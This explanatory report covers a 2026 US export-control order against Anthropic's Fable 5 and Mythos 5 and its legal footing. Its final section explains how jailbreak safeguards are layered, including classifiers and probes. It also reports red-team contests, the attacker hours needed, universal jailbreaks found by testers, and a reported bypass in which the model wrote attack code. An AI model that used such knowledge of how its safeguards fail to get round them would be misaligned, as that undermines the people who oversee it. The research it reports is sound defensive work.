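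On June 15, a South Korean science ministry official said the government was still confirming the facts about the export order and discussing what to do, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. The official's quoted remarks do not address the suspicions about SK Telecom. Two days later, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul. It also signed a cooperation memorandum with the ministry and named SK Telecom among its local partners.

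## Does export-control law cover using a model over the internet?

The present regulations probably do not cover using a model over the internet, although no court has ruled on the question. When Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he treated that access as an export. His department had taken the opposite position on hosted software since 2009. The case for the order rests on the broad powers Congress gave the department in 2018, and anyone who challenges their use in court faces unusual obstacles.

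### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items". One of its stated purposes is to keep items from people who would use them to disrupt critical infrastructure, which fits concerns about AI-driven hacking. But this power applies to items that are transferred, so to use it against Anthropic, the government has to identify an item and show that a foreigner receives it.

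In the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export, most simply, as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". It also defines a deemed export as releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the version that a computer runs. A company can therefore let a Brazilian employee in Boston run a controlled program without a license, but it may need one to show that employee the source code.

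Under *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that "potential access" to technology is not one.

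"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Mayer Brown quotes the act's definition, which covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Information counts as technology only if it relates to another item in this way, as a blueprint for an engine does.

Suppose a user in Paris asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract. The weights stay on the server. The summary crosses the border, but it is not information anyone needs to build or operate a controlled item. If the same user moves to Boston, nothing leaves the country, and the government would have to argue that the summary reveals the technology inside the model.

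### Weights, answers and use

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling, and the choice determines who loses access.

| Object of control | Who loses access | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Good |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who request, for example, working attack code | Arguable |
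| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user and foreign employee | Poor |

A control on weights would have little effect on ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would affect Anthropic staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein warns that these may include researchers the company needs to fix the flaws that worry the government. It would also cover a cloud company that wanted to keep a copy of the model in a foreign data center, since this would require sending the weights out of the country.

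The government's legal case has gaps even for model weights. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name the controlled items for which the two models are "required". He also listed the models themselves as the item being controlled, which Commerce had never done before. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before it could have referred to AI chatbots.

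The theory that the model's answers are exports is more inventive. If Fable 5 writes a program for breaking into a computer network and sends it to someone in Moscow, the program may itself be controlled technology, or information necessary to develop controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. On this theory, Anthropic exports something only when the model gives such an answer, so foreigners could still use it for help with a contract or a recipe.

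To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers and that blocking every foreigner is the only safe precaution. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter named the models but no particular answers, and that an answer the model has not yet written is at most "potential access". The precautionary argument is also hard to limit, because many online services could occasionally give a foreigner some controlled information.

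The order's text covered any use of the models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to "the mere usage" of a model. Commerce kept to this reading of the law when it relaxed the order. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote on June 26 that a license would no longer be necessary to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. He used these export terms even though the organizations were getting hosted access rather than a copy of the model.

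The Harvard Law Review essay anticipates that Commerce would defend this theory by pointing to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. If using a model lets a rival copy its abilities, use might amount to a release. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

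This reply works best for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports. Sending a program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. But a hosted model's customers abroad do not receive the program, so Commerce would still need to explain what had been sent to them. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary subscriber asks. It might justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts, but it gives little reason to restrict ordinary subscribers abroad.

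### End-use controls

Many export controls are based on a list of sensitive items, but an end-use control is based on the customer and the customer's purpose, and can apply to an unlisted item. Lutnick cited an end-use control on military intelligence, section 744.22 of the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that section requires a company to get a license to export any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is meant for a military-intelligence use or user from certain countries. The section lists agencies from ten of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence "end use" as work on weapons and other military equipment in support of such an agency, so breaking into a power company's network with Fable 5 might not qualify. The government would do better to rely on the rule for military-intelligence "end users", which covers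 an agency like Russia's GRU regardless of how it plans to use the item.

The section also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such a user, even if the company suspects nothing. It covers these users "wherever located", so BIS can require licenses for sales outside the ten countries. If officials believed that a Chinese agency was using a front company in Singapore, they could require a license for sales to that company.

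Lutnick went much further by requiring a license for every foreigner. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the fear of military-intelligence use, but says that a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent. The regulation refers to "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and "any destination worldwide" is hard to read as specific. The regulation also lets BIS require a license for an export that did not previously need one, but it does not say that BIS can turn something else into an export.

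In the letter, Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a license, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 "with a presumption of denial". That presumption is sensible for a sale to the GRU, but it would apparently also have applied to a French hospital that wanted to use Fable 5.

### How BIS uses is-informed letters

BIS can issue an is-informed letter quickly because few people have to agree to it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not formally sign off on a letter that creates the need for a license.

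Kessler denied that the June letter was a reaction to a call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the decision rested on an assessment of the risks of letting the model spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. He did not describe its findings.

BIS has sent many such letters about chips, including some to Nvidia in 2025 about products for China, according to HSF Kramer. Just Security adds that the letters often come before a broader public rule. With chips, there is little room to argue about whether an export occurs, because a physical object leaves the country and BIS knows who is buying it.

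The letters have a drawback even where the law clearly allows them, because other companies cannot read them and so cannot tell what BIS would object to in their own products. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

Lutnick's other legal ground deals with letters more directly. The 2018 act, in the text published by Justia, allows interim controls on emerging technology, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This is probably the statute's best sentence for the government, because Congress plainly had is-informed letters in mind. But the power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection calls for a process with public notice and comment.

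The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process, and if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler's testimony only partly answers their questions. He was comparing is-informed letters with license applications, and he did not say how or when anyone had identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that an "interim" control is pointless if it has to wait for public comment, but that argument does not account for the word "identified".

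### Hosted software and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on whether companies needed licenses for foreigners who used their software over the internet. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's consistent position was that remote access is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. For example, a foreign customer of an online accounting program enters figures and gets back a balance sheet, but the program stays on the provider's server.

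Cloud companies built their businesses around those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. An agency can change how it interprets its rules, but if BIS had done so for remote access in general, it had told only Anthropic.

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted to give BIS the power that Lutnick later assumed he had. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access to an American item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The controls could apply even if the person and the item were both in the United States, as long as they were in different places. The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

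The bill's wording suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover remote access. The bill adds "remote access" after "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" throughout the 2018 act, and in one place after "release". These additions would serve little purpose if one of those terms already covered remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence against the order.

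The bill is useful evidence but not decisive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's view in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. The three BIS opinions are stronger evidence because BIS issued them itself and now takes the opposite position.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's page on the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's page of the same name. Senator David McCormick introduced his version in December 2025, and it went to the same committee (WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*).

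If the bill became law, a future order like the June one would be much easier to defend because the government would no longer have to prove an export. It would still have to show that the model is an "item" under the act. The bill would also require the department to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, though the department would not need their approval.

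Two other members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a narrower bill on June 26, the day Commerce began to relax its order. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that they want to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of rented chips to Commerce. They argued that existing controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but do not adequately address remote access to them. If the law covers chatting with a model over the internet, it would presumably also cover renting a chip that way.

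### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also added the weights of certain AI models to the control list, as entry 4E091. It did not restrict hosted access to models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat the rule as gone by June 2026, and in practice it was. The regulations formally remained until November 19, 2026, when BIS rescinded them and noted that the rule "has never been enforced". They therefore still contained an entry for weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it. His department had already dismissed the whole rule as a burden on innovation,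 so he could hardly have done so, and an entry for weights would not have covered Fable 5's users anyway.

BIS's summary of the November rule refers to the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes" in the Diffusion Rule, but does not mention weights. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS removed the weights entry. BIS kept both a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a rule on certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

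Weights now have no entry of their own on the control list, but Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. BIS could therefore still send a letter to stop a company from shipping weights to a buyer that BIS suspects of working for Chinese military intelligence. On the ordinary reading of the law, such a letter would be much safer legally than the June order.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

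"Remote access" in the title of the same November rule refers to renting computing power, not using a chatbot. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in a Malaysian data center and train its own model there. A supplier now needs a license for the chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from China or another covered place.

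The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined power. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked data centers. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license. Centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

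BIS addressed remote access by requiring a license for the chip, which physically crosses a border. It can then refuse the license because of the remote customer. This is a familiar kind of end-use control, although Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-center arrangements "contestable".

The same approach would not have worked against Fable 5's customers, because Anthropic does not ship them anything. The covered items are chips and related equipment, along with associated software and technology. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists settles whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS had five months after the Anthropic letter to put its theory into a public regulation, but evidently did not do so in this one.

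### The case for and against the order

The administration has not published a full legal defense. Kessler told Congress that BIS has the tools to limit the spread of a model. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, compared with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. He still doubted that using a model is an export.

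The statute could support a stronger argument for the government than Lutnick's letter made. Congress told the president to protect American technology by "prohibiting unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons", whether they are in the United States or abroad. It also told him to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so it should not matter that Anthropic sells subscriptions instead of software. The old distinction between having a program and using it makes less sense for a model like Mythos 5. A spy who wants to break into a bank does not need the weights if the model will find the flaw and write the attack. Hosted access serves that purpose as well as a copy would, and the spy does not have to supply the computing power.

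That last argument is the strongest, but it is mainly a reason to change the law. Congress wrote the act around exports and transfers, the EAR define those words, and for 17 years BIS read them to exclude hosted software. The Harvard Law Review essay and Mayer Brown both find the order hard to reconcile with that history. Their objection is most convincing for Fable 5's ordinary users and weakest for the foreign employees at Anthropic who worked with the weights. A court could reasonably uphold the order for those employees and reject it for everyone else.

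The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the process more than to the reading of "export". It argues that Commerce imposed, without published criteria, the kind of mandatory approval system that the June 2 executive order had disclaimed. The 2018 act gives this complaint some legal support, since it calls for controls that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and lets officials use their authority only to further all of its stated policies. But those policies include protecting national security and adapting to new threats, and judges would be reluctant to tell the Secretary of Commerce how to balance them.

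The government could instead have used its power under the 2018 act to control what Americans do for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", which applies even when no item is transferred. That power would cover the danger Lutnick described, but it would not justify cutting off every foreigner. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could impose a broader control by using 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the control list, and publishing the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then know whether the control applied to their models.

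The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover certain cloud-based services. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, that act would be an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, and the emergency-powers act, unlike the export-control act, has an exception for information.

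### Obstacles to a court challenge

A company that objects to a federal decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. Congress mostly ruled out such suits over export controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the government's functions under the export-control act from the Administrative Procedure Act's public-comment requirements and judicial-review provisions.

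A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the official had no power to issue it. The second argument is hard to win, because a court will want a clear violation of the statute, not just a doubtful interpretation. Lutnick's reading of "export" does not have to be the best one if a judge will overturn it only when it is plainly impossible. But the exemption does not obviously excuse him from the notice-and-comment process for emerging technology, because the export-control act itself requires it.

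A legal challenge could also rest on free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged export rules on encryption code, and held that source code could be protected expression. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Because Fable 5's answers are text, Americans who lost access to them could claim a right to receive information. The government would reply that it was restricting a hacking tool, not an opinion. That argument is fairly good for attack code but much weaker for the essays and contracts that most people ask for.

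The EAR make room for free expression by exempting some published software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception, section 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic because so many people were using Fable 5. But Anthropic's best argument is that customers never receive the model, and if so, it is difficult to say that the company has published it. The exception would fit much better for a model whose weights anyone can download.

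The Berman Amendment to the emergency-powers act contains a more explicit exception, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials." It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers qualify. Lutnick reportedly cited only the export-control act and the EAR, so the exception would matter only if the government invoked emergency powers to defend the order.

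### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose litigation-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the US in federal court in Washington on June 23, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. The company had been using Fable 5 to build and run its platform, and it has employees in Canada.

Legion says it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model and that the government exceeded its powers under both the export-control act and the emergency-powers act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Its complaint also includes the informational-materials argument. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Fable 5 had been available for three days. The company claimed that each day without it was eroding its ability to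 survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

Legion's employees in Canada matter to the case because the order was meant to exclude them. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, and the government could argue that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. It could not make that argument about the staff in Canada.

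A week after Legion sued, Lutnick formally withdrew the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). No ruling or dismissal in the case has been publicly reported. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force, unless the government is likely to do the same thing again. Kessler may have helped Legion show that a repeat is likely when he warned in July that BIS could use its "tools" against developers that bypass the voluntary review process, as S&P Global reports. Anthropic would have been a more natural plaintiff, since the order bound it directly, but it chose to negotiate.

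## Can a provider block every jailbreak?

A provider almost certainly cannot block every jailbreak as long as the model is capable of the dangerous task and the public can send it requests. It can make jailbreaks rarer, narrower and harder to find, and by 2026 some providers were doing this well. Officials reportedly required more than this for Fable 5's return.

### What officials asked for

WIRED reported on June 17, 2026, that officials said Fable 5 could return only if its safeguards were impossible to circumvent. The headline called this a demand to block "all jailbreaks", which is slightly different, because some jailbreaks only get harmless answers that the safeguards block out of caution. Officials may have meant to include those, or only jailbreaks that reach the model's dangerous abilities, but a single failure would break the condition under either reading.

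Others in the administration, including Sacks, had suggested fixing the reported flaw could be enough. On June 18, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff to building a shared* (2026), a newsletter item summarizing Politico, described talks about common benchmarks for judging such incidents. The benchmarks would cover how far someone got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed and what harm could follow. They would be unnecessary if every failure were disqualifying, so the officials in WIRED's report may have been stating an opening position, or the administration may not have agreed on a position.

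Officials only partly explained their reasoning, but there is a good argument for being strict. Only the safeguards kept an ordinary Fable 5 subscriber from using the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. If someone found a way past them and posted it online, thousands of people could use it before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic could improve its filters the next day, but that would not undo an attack that had already shut down a hospital's computers. On this view, a flawed filter is a serious problem only if the model is powerful.

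### How the safeguards fit together

Refusal training is part of the model, so a user who persuades the model to cooperate has defeated it. Safety classifiers are separate systems that the user does not talk to directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its classifiers. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers exploited this separation, because an answer can seem harmless without the request. The newer classifier reads the request and the answer together as the model writes, and can stop the answer partway through.

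Running a second AI system on every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first is a linear probe, a check that needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000.

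Several layers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers.

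Misuse monitoring examines stored conversations after they take place. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, a policy it says has real drawbacks with customers. Monitoring can reveal a jailbreak that the classifiers missed, and the company can then close accounts or train a better classifier.

### The safety margin

A classifier cannot simply divide cybersecurity requests into good and bad ones. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories it uses:

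- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, or breaking into a network to test its defenses. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways to tell who they are.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction.
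- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates. The classifiers should let it through, though they sometimes fail to.

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests on purpose, and it calls these requests the safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic initially left a wide safety margin in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Even someone who wanted help understanding a blood test would get an answer from a weaker model. The company says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, it introduced a more precise classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still does not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, where harmful and useful work can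 be nearly identical. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak gets an answer that falls inside the margin and is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

Amazon reported a bypass that Anthropic classed as minor, but Anthropic's own categories make that rating debatable. Finding flaws fits the low-risk category, but Fable 5 also wrote attack code, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic defended the rating by saying that weaker models could write the same code. Someone who looked only at the type of task could reasonably have called the bypass narrow but harmful.

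### Why the failure rate never reaches zero

Suppose, as an invented example, that one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the safeguards become 100 times better, so that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls to about 1%. But in 100,000 attempts the chance is again about 63%, and hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

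This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent and that the provider does not respond. In practice, someone who repeats one bad idea 1,000 times may never succeed, while a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and succeeds more often than the calculation predicts. If the provider closes an account after ten failed attempts, the attack becomes slower and more expensive but is still possible, because each account has about a 1% chance of success and an attacker needs 100 accounts to reach 63%.

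A provider could respond by making its filter stricter, but a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, and one harmful request would still get through. About 99 of every 100 blocked requests would be harmless, even though the filter classifies 99% of requests correctly.

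If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would stop about 500 instead of 10,000. A better classifier can therefore greatly reduce the harm to ordinary users. Catching every harmful request is harder, because a provider that simply lowers the blocking threshold will also stop more harmless ones.

The second example assumes someone can say for certain which 100 requests are harmful. In cybersecurity, the same request to find a flaw could come from a program's owner or from a thief. The example also assumes attackers send the same requests whatever the filter does. Once they rewrite blocked requests, a 99% catch rate measured on old attacks may no longer hold.

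### The theoretical limits

Yotam Wolf and colleagues gave more general reasons to doubt perfect safeguards in their 2023 paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They studied training that makes a bad behavior rarer without removing it completely. Under their mathematical assumptions, some prompt will always bring the behavior back. The result applies to the model alone, without classifiers around it, and does not establish how long an attacker would take to find the prompt.

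*LLM Censorship*, by David Glukhov and colleagues, argues that no filter can decide in every case whether an answer has a forbidden meaning, and that users can combine permitted answers to get a forbidden result. It recommends treating this as a computer security problem, where engineers expect some defenses to fail and plan for it.

Neither paper rules out safeguards that are too difficult for almost anyone to beat. Researchers have since been measuring how difficult safeguards are to beat.

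### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Anthropic's first large test shows that strict filtering can make a model refuse many ordinary requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave outside testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards for a universal jailbreak. They estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417, and reported that none succeeded. But the tested version refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They also reported a refusal rate of 0.38% on live traffic for another system, which added 23% to computing costs.

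Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests on four later systems, with eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They used AI graders to compare each answer with one from an unprotected model. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, on more than five of the eight questions, it got an answer at least half as good as the unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused |
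|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the previous generation worked on all eight questions, and testers took 27 hours on average to find them. No tester found such an attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The researchers conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is very little evidence for ranking it above the two-stage version. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about half the time. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final system used about one-fortieth as much as the second system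 in the table.

According to a footnote, no contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A system can therefore withstand hundreds of thousands of attempts and still fail against better attackers.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But the large difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

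Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the effort required had risen sharply. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak that got it to help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method.

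AISI also found that safeguards against biological misuse were usually harder to bypass than those for other subjects, and that some recent models could still be jailbroken with simple, widely available methods. More capable models were not noticeably more resistant to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work companies put into their defenses.

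Expert hours may not remain a reliable measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a computer can do most of the searching, an attack that once took a specialist a week may take little human time.

### How Fable 5 performed

Testing of Fable 5 before launch found no universal jailbreak. The testing included an outside contest with rewards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. AISI also took part in the testing, so if Anthropic's account is complete, Fable 5 was an exception to the institute's record of breaking everything it tested. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually.

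CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's summary does not include the hours the researchers spent, the number of attempts or the rate of false alarms.

In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of four models. The researchers tested each model with the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. None of the attacks was universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were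 universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The group also estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two stronger models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. These estimates are for searches with FAR.AI's own tools, and a skilled attacker might spend less.

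Many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered even if every attack in a sample like this fails. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI's components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a success rate of one in a million would leave about 100 working attacks. The researchers also left out the often more powerful methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses.

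GPT-5.6 shows how much the choice of test matters. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with the attacks that AISI reported, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none. Another possible reason is that FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks, while AISI's experts could keep trying new ones.

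### Should a provider hold back a model it cannot guarantee?

Someone who accepts all this evidence could still defend the officials' condition by arguing that Anthropic chose to sell Fable 5 to the public. If it could not guarantee the model's safeguards, it could have kept the model private, as it did with Mythos Preview.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is probably true of a rule that covers every model, because AISI's record suggests that almost none would pass. But a government could limit the rule to models as dangerous as Mythos, and then most releases could go ahead.

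A better objection is that holding Fable 5 back would hurt defenders. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that models have to help defenders find flaws "or we won't be able to scale our defense against attackers". Project Glasswing gives that help to selected organizations, but a small company that maintains a widely used program may not be among them. Holding the model back would also deny it to everyone who wants it for work unrelated to security.

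Strong safeguards on the leading models have some value even if they only delay misuse, because they give society time to prepare. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so other developers will probably reach the same ability before long, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Keeping a model private is a more secure way to gain this time, but fewer people can then use the model to prepare.

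The main problem with demanding a guarantee is that testers can show that a jailbreak exists but cannot prove that none does. Even restricting access would not provide a guarantee, since someone could steal a Glasswing member's password. The case for holding a model back is strong when a single jailbreak could be catastrophic and experts can break the safeguards in a few hours. It is much weaker when thousands of hours of attacks have found only minor problems, which is how Anthropic described Fable 5.

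A developer could come closer to a guarantee by preventing the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. AISI has reported early evidence that removing some harmful data before training can work without damaging useful abilities. In October 2026, it found that such filtering was effective in biological models with published weights, though further training might undo it. The approach looks much less promising for cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw requires much the same understanding as exploiting it.

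### Standards that someone could check

The simplest alternative to "no jailbreaks" is "no known universal jailbreak". Anthropic says Fable 5 met that standard on the day of the order. But a company could meet it by not searching thoroughly. Testers would also have to agree on what "universal" means. An attack that worked on seven of eight questions would count as universal under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues could still report that no jailbreak had answered all eight.

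Hours of expert effort are a better measure of how hard an attack is, provided that testers report the time to the first success, which is closer to what an attacker would face than the total. Testers spent 1,736 hours in total attacking Anthropic's final classifier system, but the tester who found its one serious weakness needed only 30. A regulator would also want to know who the experts were and whether they had automated tools, and would have to repeat the test as those tools improved.

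Judging providers by how quickly they fix jailbreaks assumes that some jailbreaks will succeed. This suits hosted models, which the provider can update for everyone at once, but cannot work for weights that people have already downloaded. An outside tester could measure the time from the first report until the attack stops working. Anthropic announced a new classifier 18 days after the order. A strict deadline could lead providers to block more innocent requests, because widening the safety margin is often the quickest fix. Blocking one technique may also leave similar ones working.

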